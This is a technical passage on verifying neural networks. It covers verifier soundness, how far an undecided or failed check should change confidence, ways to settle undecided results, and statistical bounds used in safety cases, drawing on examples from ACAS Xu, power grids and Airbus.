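Adoption of certificates has been slow. The organisers of the 2025 competition called mandatory certificates a longer-term goal, and the 2026 rules still gave full points for a proof without one. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) leaves importing such proofs into general-purpose theorem provers to future work. A certificate would not have exposed Order2 or Order3 anyway, because those networks behave normally in exact arithmetic.

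#### Proving the method sound

Another approach is to prove the verifier's method correct once, for all the networks it might run on. Experts used to do this by hand for each new method. Singh, Sarita and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers*, automated it with a tool called ProveSound. The user writes down the rule the method uses to bound each operation. For ReLU, DeepPoly's rule includes the upper bound u(s − l)/(u − l) from the two-neuron example. ProveSound uses a general-purpose solver to check whether any values of l, u and s break the rule. If none do, the rule is safe for every such neuron in every network.

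ProveSound proved DeepPoly's ReLU rule in about two seconds, and its rule for connected layers of up to 2,048 neurons in about 15 minutes. It also found errors that the researchers had planted at random in the rules. The researchers did not apply it to smooth functions such as the sigmoid, for which it may be undecidable whether a rule is sound.

ProveSound checks the rules, not the code that applies them. It proved DeepPoly's rule for average pooling sound, but it could not have caught the average-pooling fault in auto_LiRPA, which was in the library's code. ProveSound's proofs also assume real-number arithmetic, so they don't rule out rounding errors.

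### Publishing the exceptions

Analysts of ordinary software have long worked with tools that are only partly sound. Livshits, Sridharan and colleagues (2015) wrote in *In Defense of Soundiness* that every realistic whole-program analysis tool they knew of made deliberately unsound choices. A typical tool over-approximates the behaviour of most features of a programming language but ignores a few. JavaScript's "eval" command, for example, runs text as code, and the text may not exist until the program runs. A sound tool would have to assume that the command could do anything, which would make its results too vague to use, so many tools assume that it does nothing.

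Livshits and colleagues call such tools "soundy", meaning sound except for specific features that experts know about. They propose that researchers clearly identify the exceptions, explain their implications and measure their effect on the programs under analysis. Smaragdakis, a co-author, adds in slides that published soundness proofs for these tools apply only to a limited version of the language.

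One objection is that users will ignore the list. According to the article itself, papers tend to mention exceptions in passing, and a casual reader may wrongly conclude that the tool is sound. Even a careful reader gains little from "sound except for eval" if nearly every large JavaScript program uses eval.

Researchers can measure how often these exceptions matter. *An Experimental Evaluation of Deliberate Unsoundness in a Static Program Analyzer* did this for Clousot, an analyser of .NET programs. The researchers listed Clousot's deliberately unsound assumptions and added code to six open-source projects to record when a running program broke one. Clousot had analysed 33% of the methods (the routines that make up a program) soundly. In the rest it relied on unsound assumptions, which the running programs broke in 2% to 26% of methods. The researchers inspected those methods by hand and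 found no error that Clousot had missed as a result.

This is encouraging, but it covers one tool and only the behaviour that occurred in those runs. The technique is a better answer to the objection than the percentages are, because a list precise enough to turn into automatic checks can protect users who never read it.

Network verifiers have exceptions that belong on such a list. Szász and colleagues report that the code behind β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN ignores rounding errors completely. Kaulen and colleagues note that NNV, another competition tool, has a mode for larger networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees. If an engineer writes "proved by NNV" without naming the mode, readers can't tell whether the guarantee is probabilistic.

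### What to report with a pass

A report of a passed check should state four conditions alongside the result.

| Condition | What to state |
|---|---|
| Property | The exact statement, the file the verifier read, and the hazard the property is meant to rule out |
| Input set | The permitted range of every input, and the parts of the operating domain that lie outside it |
| Numerical assumptions | Whether the proof covers exact or rounded arithmetic, and the precision, hardware, software libraries and batch size used in operation |
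| Tool version | The versions of the verifier and its libraries, the mode used, the known exceptions, and any certificate with the checker that confirmed it |

The library's version matters even if nobody knows of a fault when the check is run. When the pooling error in auto_LiRPA was found, engineers could tell whether it affected their older proofs only if they had recorded the library's version and knew which layers their network contained. The numerical assumptions may also no longer hold when the deployment changes. If a company moves a network to a new GPU, or starts processing inputs in batches of ten instead of one at a time, it must repeat the check or explain why the change cannot affect the result.

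## How far a failed check should lower confidence

Suppose an engineer is 90% confident that a network has a certain property, and a sound verifier then fails to prove it. A proof would have raised her confidence to 100%, so the failure to find one must lower it. How far it falls depends on how often the verifier succeeds on networks that have the property.

### Crude checks and precise ones

Suppose that 900 of 1,000 models like hers are safe, meaning that they have the property. Let c be the share of safe models that the verifier can prove safe. If c is 0.4, the verifier succeeds on 360 of the safe models and fails on the other 540. It also fails on all 100 unsafe models, because it is sound. Of these 640 failures, 540 are on safe models, so her confidence should fall from 90% to 84%.

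If c is 0.95, the verifier proves that 855 of the 900 safe models are safe and fails on the other 45. It again fails on all 100 unsafe ones, so only 45 of the 145 models it fails on, or 31%, are safe. After a failure from the first verifier, she should still think that her network is probably safe, but after the same result from the second, she should think that it probably isn't.

For any prior probability p that the model is safe, Bayes' theorem gives

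P(safe | not proved) = p(1 − c) / (p(1 − c) + 1 − p).

The numerator is the share of all models that are safe but unproved, and the denominator adds the share that are unsafe. The calculation is easier in odds, which are the probability that the model is safe divided by the probability that it isn't. A failed check multiplies the odds by 1 − c. Her odds start at 9 to 1 and fall to 5.4 to 1 with the crude verifier, or 0.45 to 1 with the precise one. A verifier that never proves anything has a c of 0, so its failures don't change the odds.

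A small bug in the verifier barely changes this result. If the crude verifier wrongly "proved" 5 of the 100 unsafe models safe, 540 of the 635 models that failed the check would be safe, which is 85% instead of 84%.

Ordinary software testing follows the same pattern. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) illustrates this with invented probabilities for a program that is about 98.5% likely to be correct before testing. The test oracle, which decides whether each output is right, may itself be wrong. If the program fails its tests, confidence that it is correct falls to 59%. If the assessors first insist on a specification that is easy to test, the oracle becomes more reliable, so a failure is stronger evidence against the program's correctness and lowers confidence to 36%.

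### Adding a search for counterexamples

Engineers usually run a search for counterexamples alongside the verifier. Let a be the share of unsafe models in which the search finds one. If a is 0.8, the search finds counterexamples in 80 of the 100 unsafe models and misses 20. With the crude verifier, 540 safe models and 20 unsafe ones remain undecided, so 96% of the undecided models are safe. An undecided result should therefore raise the engineer's confidence from 90% to 96%, even without a proof.

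This happens because the search removes four-fifths of the unsafe models, while the verifier removes only two-fifths of the safe ones. In general, an undecided result multiplies the odds of safety by

(1 − c) / (1 − a).

Here the ratio is 0.6/0.2 = 3, which raises the odds that the model is safe from 9:1 to 27:1. The formula does not require the verifier and the search to be independent, because c applies only to safe models and a only to unsafe ones. A sound verifier cannot prove an unsafe model safe, and a search cannot find a real counterexample in a safe model. An undecided result raises confidence when a is larger than c and lowers it when a is smaller.

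The table shows the confidence that remains after a failed check, with c at 0.4 for the crude verifier and 0.95 for the precise one. In the cases that include a search, a is 0.8 and the result is undecided.

| Prior confidence | Crude, no search | Precise, no search | Crude, with search | Precise, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 38% | 5% | 75% | 20% |
| 90% | 84% | 31% | 96% | 69% |
| 99% | 98% | 83% | 99.7% | 96% |

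The values 0.4 and 0.8 are realistic for at least one tool. SuperSimple, the baseline verifier in the 2026 competition, proved 54 of the 139 ACAS Xu properties that turned out to be true and refuted 38 of the 47 that were false, so c was 0.39 and a was 0.81. Three-quarters of all the properties were true, compared with nine-tenths of those it left undecided.

On SoundnessBench, the same tool's search found none of the hidden counterexamples, so a was 0. It proved 11 of the 14 or 15 true properties, so c was about 0.75. About a quarter of all the properties were true, but only 6% to 8% of the undecided ones were true.

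### When the absence of a proof is evidence

"Nobody has proved that this model is safe, so it is unsafe" is an argument from ignorance, which logic textbooks have listed as a fallacy since John Locke. Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength*, conclude that the strength of such arguments depends on their content, chiefly the sensitivity of the test and the prior belief, and not on their logical form. Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, compare the argument that ghosts exist because nobody has proved that they don't with the argument that a drug is safe because nobody has found any side effects. The drug argument can be a good one if the trials would probably have revealed any side effects.

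For a verifier, the sensitivity is c. Hahn and colleagues use a staff picnic to illustrate how sensitivity can vary. The organiser reports that Smith hasn't said he isn't coming. This means little if nobody has replied yet, but if everyone has replied, Smith must be coming. Philosophers call this kind of completeness epistemic closure, and it comes in degrees. A precise verifier is like an organiser who has heard from nearly everyone, so its failure to verify a model is informative.

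A source can also say yes, no or nothing, just as a check can return proved, refuted or undecided. Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Damned by Faint Praise*, studied the third case by asking 95 students to rate an applicant for a mathematics degree. A reference from his mathematics teacher that mentioned only his punctuality and smart appearance lowered their ratings, but the same words from a tutor who hardly knew him had no reliable effect. Students could expect the teacher to mention any mathematical talent, whereas they had no reason to expect this of the tutor. Silence counts against a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is false than when it is true. Likewise, an undecided result counts against the claim only if c is larger than a.

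Eva and Hartmann (2017) prove in *When No Reason For Is A Reason Against* that, under modest assumptions, failing to find an argument for a claim can lower its probability. They discuss the objection that the same reasoning applies to the opposite claim if nobody has found an argument for that either. They accept that someone who weighs only one of the two missing arguments will usually be ignoring relevant evidence.

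When a check finds neither a proof nor a counterexample, it is easy to misreport the result by counting only one of the two absences. With c at 0.4, a at 0.8 and a prior of 90%, counting both gives a confidence of 96%. A critic who mentions only the missing proof would arrive at 84%, and a vendor who mentions only the missing counterexample would arrive at 98%.

A regulator may still require a proof before approving the system. This requirement determines who has to produce evidence but doesn't affect how likely the model is to be safe.

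### Where the two rates come from

To measure c and a, engineers need comparable models whose true status they know. A verifier's own record is not enough, because it doesn't show whether the undecided properties are true. In the main track of the 2026 competition, the winner proved 1,982 properties, refuted 1,182 and left 208 undecided. If all 208 were true, c would be 0.91 and a would be 1; if all were false, c would be 1 and a would be 0.85. The totals fit both cases equally well, yet an undecided result from this tool would always mean that the property is true in the first case and false in the second.

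SuperSimple's rates on ACAS Xu are known because stronger tools settled every property it left undecided. The strongest tool's rates can't be measured this way, because nobody has a stronger one to settle what it leaves undecided. Leaving out the cases that no tool can settle would make the estimate of c too high, because those cases include the safe models that are hardest to prove safe.

Engineers can also build test models with known answers. SoundnessBench does this for unsafe networks. For safe ones, they could take a network that a verifier has already proved safe and rewrite it with ReluSplitter, which makes it harder to verify but doesn't change the function it computes, so the original proof still applies. But artificial models may not resemble the one under review, so rates measured on them are best treated as a supplement.

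The comparison also has to account for training. Networks trained with interval bounds are easier to verify than others, so a failed check on one of them is stronger evidence against it. Measurements can also go out of date. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) describe a test oracle that engineers had validated on the previous version of a system, before the requirements changed slightly. Without further information about the oracle and the changes, Bloomfield and Rushby give the old validation no weight.

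The value of a is usually less certain than that of c. Many searches choose each new input based on how the model responded to earlier ones, so their success on old models may not carry over to a model that responds differently. A developer may also have trained the new model to resist the same search, which makes counterexamples harder to find even if there are just as many. If the true value of a in the earlier example is 0.2 instead of 0.8, an undecided result lowers confidence from 90% to 87%, whereas the engineer thought it raised confidence to 96%.

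#### Using ranges

An engineer who cannot defend single values can use ranges. The final confidence rises with p and a and falls with c, so she only has to calculate the two extremes. Suppose she thinks c is between 0.3 and 0.6, and a is between 0.5 and 0.8. With a prior of 90%, an undecided result leaves her between 88% and 97% confident. If the prior could be anywhere from 70% to 95%, the range widens to between 65% and 99%. Most of the uncertainty now comes from the prior, so better measurements of c and a would not help her much.

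People will often disagree about the prior. The developer may start at 99% and the regulator at 50%, and no verifier can be used to determine who is right. They can still agree on the factor (1 − c)/(1 − a) and each apply it to their own odds. The calculation can also be reversed to find the prior needed for a given final confidence. To be 99% confident after a verifier fails without a search, a reader must have started at 99.4% with the crude verifier or 99.95% with the precise one. The developer then has to defend that prior with evidence from outside the check.

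The prior must not include the result of the search. If the engineer was 90% confident partly because simulations had found no violation, and the search mostly repeats those simulations, multiplying by the full factor counts the same evidence twice. She should either use her confidence from before the simulations as the prior or measure *a* only on unsafe models that the simulations would have missed.

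### Doubt in a case with many parts

A property of one network is normally a small part of a safety case, and doubts about the parts add up. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) calculates the effect for a fragment of a published case about AI and cyberattacks. The fragment claims that detecting a new type of AI-enabled attack and taking the AI system offline will take at most seven days. Three subclaims support this: monitoring detects the attack within one day, staff revise the safety case within the next five, and the operators shut the system down within one more day.

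The fragment has seven components that need a probability. Each of the three subclaims depends on a piece of evidence and on a side claim about that evidence, which makes six. The seventh is the assumption that the subclaims together establish the main claim.

Barrett and colleagues assumed that the seven components are independent and must all hold, so the probability of the whole is the product of the seven probabilities. If the components are equally probable, each must have a probability of about 99.3% for confidence in the whole to reach 95%, since 0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95. With 95% confidence in each component, confidence in the whole would be only 70%.

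They doubt that anyone could reach 99.3% confidence in these claims, and the fragment is only part of a much larger case. With 100 components, each would need 99.95%.

Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that independence is doubtful here because the same team and budget may support all three subclaims. Their second method adds up the doubts. Seven doubts of 0.71% total 5%, so each component again needs 99.3%. This method doesn't require independence, although they list it as an assumption, because the chance that at least one component fails can never exceed the sum of the separate chances, however the failures are related. The requirement could be lower than 99.3% if failures tend to occur together. If all seven components always failed together, 95% for each would be enough.

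An undecided check can leave such a case well short of its 95% target. Suppose one of the seven components is a property that the crude verifier failed to prove. With no search, confidence in the property is 84%, and the product is 81% even if the other six components stay at 99.3%. With the search, confidence in the property is 96% and the product is 92%, which still misses the target even though the undecided result made the property more credible than before.

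#### Parts that need not all hold

Multiplying probabilities gives a more thorough case a lower total, because every added component reduces it unless that component is certain. Bloomfield and Rushby, who had proposed both of the methods that Barrett and colleagues used, no longer recommend either for general use. In their 2025 report, they object that the results are always very low near the top of a large case and hardly reflect how the argument works. They now choose a formula according to how the parts are related. In one of their examples, three subclaims with confidences of 90%, 85% and 80% give an overall confidence from 55% to 99.7%, depending on the formula.

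Confidence is highest when the subclaims are separate lines of evidence for one conclusion, because their doubts multiply. If testing leaves a 5% doubt that a program is free of unreachable code, and static analysis leaves a 10% doubt, the two together leave 0.5%. This holds only if the two methods fail independently. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT did not fail independently, since both took the same wrong bounds from a shared library.

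For the cyberattack fragment, Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that multiplying the probabilities of the three subclaims is exactly right. Detection, revision and shutdown must all succeed, in that order, and the probability for each step already assumes that the earlier ones worked. The product is low because, under this plan, any one failure defeats the claim.

Engineers can sometimes change a system so that it doesn't rely on a component where the check fails. In the hybrid collision-avoidance system, a box of inputs that the check leaves undecided doesn't lower confidence in the network, because the aircraft uses the lookup table there instead.

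### Whether to put numbers on confidence

Most people who write safety cases don't make calculations like these. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 practitioners for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* Thirteen had a negative opinion of numerical methods, one had a positive opinion, and only two had used such a method on a real system. The interviewees came from the researchers' professional networks, so the proportions may not hold more widely.

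Their reasons still deserve serious consideration. One expected to have trouble explaining to a regulator where a figure of 86% came from. Another pointed out that two assessors could enter totally different numbers, with no way to tell whom to trust. Some thought a baseless number was worse than none, because engineers are used to trusting numbers and may stop looking for other evidence.

Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway examined twelve of the methods for NASA and got implausible results from all twelve by varying the inventors' own examples. In one example, a system counts as safe if engineers have eliminated every hazard on a list. Lowering confidence that the list is complete from 85% to 0.01% reduced confidence in the system's safety only from 89.5% to 86.4%.

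Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method avoids this because assessors must judge every claim to be true and the argument to be sound before they attach probabilities. No assessor would accept a hazard list that is almost certainly incomplete, so they would never begin the calculation. The reply deals with that example, but an undecided check is harder to accommodate, because an assessor cannot judge a property true when the verifier has failed to prove it and the other evidence makes it only 84% likely. Under their rules, the author cannot use the 84% figure as a substitute for finding more evidence, changing the claim or justifying the gap as a residual doubt.

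Both words and numbers can mislead. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, before which officials interpreted "fair chance" in different ways. They also cite the Challenger space shuttle disaster of 1986, in which managers relied on numerical risk estimates that were far too low, although engineers had serious concerns about seals in cold weather.

The objections are strongest against a single percentage for a whole safety case, which combines many personal judgements. Barrett and colleagues tried to make such judgements reproducible by having language models play a panel of experts, but a reproducible estimate can still be wrong. The objections are weaker against c and a when engineers have measured them on models with known answers, because a sceptic can inspect the models and repeat the count. After a failed check, the author can therefore report the two rates, the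 models used to measure them and the resulting range, and leave the prior open to challenge. This is more informative than calling the verifier's failure "some evidence against safety", which would describe both the drop to 84% and the drop to 31%.

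## Ways to settle or narrow an undecided result

Besides adjusting her confidence, an engineer with an undecided result can try to settle the property, or at least shrink the set of inputs for which it remains open. Her first step should depend on why the check ended undecided.

### Why the check stopped

| Reason | How to recognise it | What may help |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | The tool is still working when it reaches its limit on time or memory | A longer limit, smaller input ranges or a faster tool |
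| Loose bound | The tool finishes, but its bound goes past the limit in the property | A tighter method, or splitting the input range |
| Unsupported operation | The tool stops almost at once, usually with an error | Another tool, or a rewritten network |

Extra time helps only with a timeout. An incomplete tool that has finished with a loose bound will return the same bound if rerun. Competition scores treat all three reasons for an undecided result alike, as Ladner and colleagues explain, so the analyst has to look for the reason in the tool's own log.

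Adding support for a missing operation does not always help. Manino and colleagues ran software verifiers on neural network code, but the verifiers did not fully support C's standard mathematics library. The researchers supplied explicit code for functions such as tanh, but this brought no visible improvement. The verifiers also could not reliably check more than one layer at a time, which the new code did not address.

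*Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) gives verifiers only networks already known to be robust at the chosen input, so every timeout is a false alarm.

A safety case should still count queries that time out. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), a study of which parts of a network produce its behaviour, gave the verifier α,β-CROWN 45 seconds per query. Between 1% and 1.6% of queries timed out on three image datasets, and 5% on TaxiNet, a vision network for taxiing aircraft. The study left these timeouts out of its robustness statistics. That is reasonable when comparing research methods, but in a safety case it would exclude the queries that most need attention.

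### Searching, tightening and splitting

The usual first step is to search for a counterexample, because finding one makes further proof attempts pointless. For example, Kaulen and colleagues report that the competition tool NNV first simulates a fixed number of inputs. If none violates the property, NNV computes a rough over-approximation, then a tighter one, and finally attempts an exact analysis where it can.

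Tightening the bounds takes more computation but doesn't change what is being checked. α,β-CROWN repeatedly adjusts the lines it uses as bounds to make the final bound as tight as it can. It can also add constraints that link several neurons. Engineers can do much of this tuning by hand, as Airbus engineers did with a program analyser until it raised no alarms.

If the bounds are still too loose, the next step is to split the input range, which was enough to settle the two-neuron network. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes a procedure for timeouts in which the program cuts the widest input range at its midpoint and checks each half separately, splitting again if a half times out. A counterexample in either half refutes the whole property, and proofs for both halves prove it. In *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification*,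 Gokavarapu (2025) proves the general rule that a region contains a counterexample exactly when at least one of its parts does. The parts must cover the whole region, or a counterexample could lie in a gap.

Some tools also shrink the pieces. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) uses the linear bounds for each piece to cut away inputs that cannot be counterexamples, so the next round starts from a smaller region. The α,β-CROWN team told the organisers of the 2025 competition that this can cut problem size and running time by more than half on one family of control problems.

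The algorithm in *Clip-and-Verify* keeps a list of unsettled pieces and returns a proof only when the list is empty. If time runs out with even one piece in thousands unsettled, the overall result is "unknown". *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (2026) describes VeRAPAk, a tool that sorts pieces into safe, unsafe and unknown. It uses a fast search for counterexamples to remove unsafe pieces early, so that the slower verifier has fewer pieces to check. An "unsafe" piece contains at least one violation, though the network may behave correctly on most of its inputs.

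### Running several verifiers

One valid proof is enough to establish a property, even if other verifiers failed to find one. An engineer can therefore try a fast verifier first and pass only the undecided cases to a slower one.

Maleki and Adibi (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, tested this on small classifiers of handwritten digits. Their fast verifier uses linear programming (LP) with straight-line bounds on each neuron. Their other verifier uses semidefinite programming (SDP), which also constrains products of neuron values and usually gives tighter bounds, but takes hours per picture. A separate attack program searched for counterexamples. The table shows the results for one network with 500 hidden neurons, with the last two columns calculated by subtraction.

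| Permitted change per pixel (scale 0 to 1) | Proved by LP | Proved by SDP | Proved by either | Refuted by attack | Undecided, SDP and attack | Undecided, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 42% | 88% | 88% | 10% | 2% | 2% |
| 0.15 | 14% | 84% | 84% | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.20 | 14% | 66% | 68% | 28% | 6% | 4% |
| 0.25 | 14% | 22% | 36% | 58% | 20% | 6% |

At the largest change, adding the faster verifier reduced the undecided share from 20% to 6%. The slow verifier proved 22% of the pictures and the faster one proved 14%. Together they proved 36%, the sum of the two, so they proved no pictures in common. This is surprising, since the slow method should be the tighter of the two. Maleki and Adibi explain that its calculation often failed to converge on some inputs. Those pictures were undecided because of a numerical failure, so the simpler method could settle them where a tighter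 one would not have helped.

The reported time savings are less certain. For a change of 0.10, the average time per picture fell from 329 minutes to 191. The second figure is 58% of the first, and 58% is also the share of pictures that LP left unproved. The same calculation gives the time reported at 0.25. The times therefore appear to be calculated rather than measured, and the calculation assumes that the pictures LP left unproved take no longer to check than the rest. The study also reports a second network, but its SDP results all match the first network's, to the hundredth of a minute, which suggests that the researchers used the same measurements for both.

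*Conditional Model Checking* (Beyer, Henzinger and colleagues, 2011) reports a similar saving for ordinary programs, with measured times. The experiment checked 27 properties of Windows drivers and SSH protocol code. A thorough analysis settled all 27 in about 660 seconds. Running a quick analysis for 10 seconds first, and the thorough one only where the quick one failed, settled all 27 in about 470 seconds.

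#### Repeated proofs and repeated tests

Trying more sound verifiers adds no statistical error, because none of them can prove a false property. If they all fail, the pass rate c used to calculate confidence is the share of safe models that at least one of them proves safe. This share is at least as high as any single verifier's pass rate, so the joint failure is at least as strong evidence that the property is false as any single failure.

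Repeating a statistical test, by contrast, can raise the chance of passing an unsafe model. Suppose a test wrongly passes an unsafe model 5% of the time. A developer who reruns it ten times with new random inputs has about a 40% chance of getting at least one pass, since 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40. If the developer reports only the pass, the 5% error rate no longer applies to that result.

The remedy is to decide the number of attempts in advance and hold each one to a stricter error limit. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (Manoharan, 2026) does this for power grids. It considers eight sample sizes and keeps whichever costs least. To keep the total chance of error at 10%, it allows each size an eighth of that. This raises the smallest sample that can support a claim of at most 15% failures from 15 to 27, even when no failure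 occurs.

Real verifiers have bugs, which makes the contrast less sharp. If five tools each have an independent 1% chance of wrongly proving a particular false property, there is a 4.9% chance that at least one will. An engineer who stops at the first proof would then accept the false property. If only one tool can find a proof, she should confirm it with an independent checker or by running another tool on smaller pieces of the problem.

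### Proving the property under a condition

A verifier that runs out of time has usually proved something. Beyer and colleagues proposed that it report what it has proved instead of only "unknown". Their conditional verifier returns a condition Ψ, and the program satisfies the property as long as it stays within Ψ. If Ψ is always true, the proof is complete.

One of their examples is a short C program with two branches. The first counts to a million in a loop, then asserts that the counter has reached a million. The second multiplies x = 5 by y = 6 and asserts that the product r is at least x. One analysis can prove the first assertion without going through the loop step by step, but it cannot reason about multiplying two variables. It therefore returns the condition that r ≥ x at line 13.

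A second analysis, which tracks actual numbers, then checks only the branch that this condition leaves open and finds that 30 is at least 5, which completes the verification. The first analysis can't verify the program alone, and the second would probably run out of time or memory because it would have to go round the loop a million times.

The second tool must normally be able to use the condition. For tools that cannot, *Verification Artifacts in Cooperative Verification* (2019) describes a program called a reducer, which removes the parts that the first tool has verified. This leaves a smaller "residual program", which the second tool can check as it would any other.

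A condition can also be too strong to be useful. For example, most programs are correct on the condition that they never start, but that condition excludes all of their behaviour. Beyer and colleagues therefore look for the weakest condition the tool can establish, which excludes as little behaviour as possible. For a neural network, the condition can be that the input lies in one of a list of boxes for which the verifier has found a proof, as in the hybrid collision-avoidance system.

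The list also helps with testing. If the boxes with a proof contain 93% of the inputs, only about 70 of a thousand random tests over the whole input set will fall in the boxes without a proof. The engineer can use the list to run all thousand there.

### Measuring how much is proved

A remaining question is how much of the input set the boxes cover. The *preimage* of S is the set of inputs whose outputs lie in S. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) notes that computing the preimage exactly is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to a 3-SAT problem. An ordinary check only has to determine whether a counterexample exists.

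Practical methods compute both an under-approximation of the preimage, which contains only inputs that have the property, and an over-approximation, which contains every input that has it. Any input outside the over-approximation violates the property, and inputs in the over-approximation but not the under-approximation are undecided.

The two-neuron network with a limit of 0.9 illustrates such a measurement. The property is false, but it holds for exactly 90% of the range, from −0.9 to 0.9. With five rounds of halving, interval arithmetic proves that the property holds for 87.5% of the range and fails for every input in another 6.25%. The remaining 6.25% contains some inputs that satisfy the property and some that violate it. These percentages are more useful than the result of an ordinary check, which would report only "refuted".

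Some methods let the user request a coverage, such as 90% of the preimage, and keep splitting until they reach it. According to *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025), the sound methods of this kind have no theoretical guarantee of how much they will cover, so they estimate the coverage by sampling as they run, although the proof for each piece is certain. Other methods give only probabilistic guarantees, and an engineer who uses one needs to check whether the probability applies to the percentage or to the pieces themselves.

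These percentages usually measure volume, which can differ greatly from use. A box with 1% of the volume may contain half of the inputs the network receives, or none of them. To measure coverage by use, the engineer needs to count how many inputs in a representative record fall in boxes with a proof.

### A worked example

Suppose she has such a record, and 92% of the inputs the network is expected to receive fall in boxes with a proof, 1% in boxes with a counterexample and 7% in undecided boxes.

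She has to repair or exclude the refuted 1%. To exclude it, she programs the system to recognise inputs in those boxes and hand them to a fallback, such as a lookup table. To repair it, she retrains the network, but the proofs for the 92% don't apply to the retrained network. She must run all the checks again, and the new percentages may be worse.

For the undecided 7%, she draws 3,000 inputs at random, in the proportions expected in use, and runs the network on each. None violates the property. If the true failure rate in this part were r, the chance of seeing no failure would be

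(1 − r)³⁰⁰⁰.

Independent random tests of the undecided part can bound its failure rate. Manoharan shows that if no test fails, a bound of r with error probability δ needs at least ln δ / ln(1 − r) tests. For r = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, that is 2,995 tests. If all of them pass, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate in the undecided part is at most about 0.1%.

The boxes with a proof contribute no failures, and the fallback handles the excluded ones. The network's overall failure rate is therefore at most

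0.07 × 0.001 = 0.00007,

or about 7 in 100,000 inputs. The fallback's own failures would come on top of this.

Without the proofs, she would have needed about 43,000 tests with no failure to support the same figure. If she can get random inputs only by recording real use, she would still need to record about 43,000 to obtain her 3,000, because only 7% of them fall in the undecided part. She could skip the test for the rest, but this saves much time only if each test is slow, such as a long simulation.

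The tests also have to be independent. Three thousand consecutive frames from one camera may show only a handful of different situations, and the formula would then give a bound that is far too low. The 7% is also an estimate. If it comes from 10,000 independently recorded inputs, the true share could easily be 6.5% or 7.5%.

If one test had failed, the upper bound would have risen to about 0.16% in the undecided part, or 11 in 100,000 overall. She could have excluded the box containing this new counterexample, but she would then have needed a fresh sample. Deleting the failure and counting the other 2,999 tests as a clean pass would be another way of repeating a test until it passes.

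Whether 7 in 100,000 is low enough depends on how often the network acts. At one decision per second, this bound would allow a failure every four hours on average.

### When use changes

The proofs hold however often each input occurs, but the figure of 7 in 100,000 depends on those frequencies. If the operator moves the system somewhere busier and the undecided share rises from 7% to 35%, the overall bound rises to 35 in 100,000, even if the failure rate within that share stays below 0.1%.

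The mix of inputs within the undecided part can change as well, and this can raise the failure rate much more. Suppose the network fails on one rare kind of encounter that made up 0.05% of the undecided inputs during testing. The 3,000 tests had a 22% chance of missing it. If the same encounter later makes up 10% of the undecided inputs, the unchanged network fails on 0.7% of all inputs, or 700 in 100,000, which is a hundred times the bound.

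An adversary who discovers that encounter can produce it every time. The failure rate is then 100%, and random tests drawn from ordinary use can't bound it, however many are run. The safety case can still make the weaker claim that the network fails no more often than inputs fall in the undecided boxes. The operator can count those inputs while the system runs, without knowing the correct outputs, and can set an alarm for a rising count. Against a serious adversary, the undecided boxes need the same treatment as the refuted ones.

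Manoharan measured how badly a statistical bound can fail under such a shift, using models of power grids. Operators need to know whether losing any single line would overload another. A full calculation for every possible outage is slow, so a quick approximate score selects some outages to skip. Manoharan set the bound so that, with 90% confidence, at most 15% of the skipped outages would be dangerous.

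On a model grid with 1,354 nodes, a threshold chosen from past data failed once conditions changed, and 67% of the skipped outages would have caused an overload. Adjusting the threshold as results came in did not solve the problem, because the score no longer separated dangerous outages from safe ones. Under stress, the score predicted no overload for 97% of a group of outages that all caused one.

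Manoharan's alternative runs the full calculation on a new random sample of outages in each period and skips it for only as many of the others as the sample results support. On the same grid, 1.1% of the skipped outages were dangerous. The method needed the full calculation for 47% of all outages, whereas the old threshold had skipped it for nearly all of them.

In a second experiment, on a grid with 300 nodes, a controller that minimised cost replaced the usual way of running the generators. The share of dangerous outages rose from 30% to 61%. With the old threshold, 16.6% of the skipped outages were dangerous, just over the limit. With the threshold reset using fresh samples, 4.3% were, but the share of outages that needed the full calculation rose from 54% to 84%.

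The engineer in the worked example could also draw new samples during operation, but her limit of 0.1% needs about 3,000 tests per period, compared with a few dozen for a limit of 15%. At one decision per second, with 7% of inputs undecided, 3,000 undecided inputs take about 12 hours to arrive, so a shift could do harm for half a day before a full new sample was available. Even a full sample limits only the share of failures. Manoharan acknowledges that any particular skipped outage on the grid may still be dangerous, and suggests that operators always run the full calculation for the few outages with the worst consequences.

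## How aviation, nuclear and defence engineers treat unresolved results

Splitting, retesting and switching tools can still leave some results undecided. Aircraft and nuclear engineers had to decide how to handle such results long before anyone verified a neural network.

### Airbus and the analyser Astrée

Astrée is a sound program analyser designed to prove that a C program can never cause a run-time error, such as dividing by zero, writing outside an array or computing a number too large for its format. Like DeepPoly, it uses over-approximation. It over-approximates the values each variable can take and raises an alarm wherever one of those values would cause an error. In *Astrée*, Delmas and Souyris describe how Airbus engineers ran the analyser in the mid-2000s on a control program of about 200,000 lines with more than 10,000 global variables. Each run took about six hours on a PC, and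 the first produced 467 alarms.

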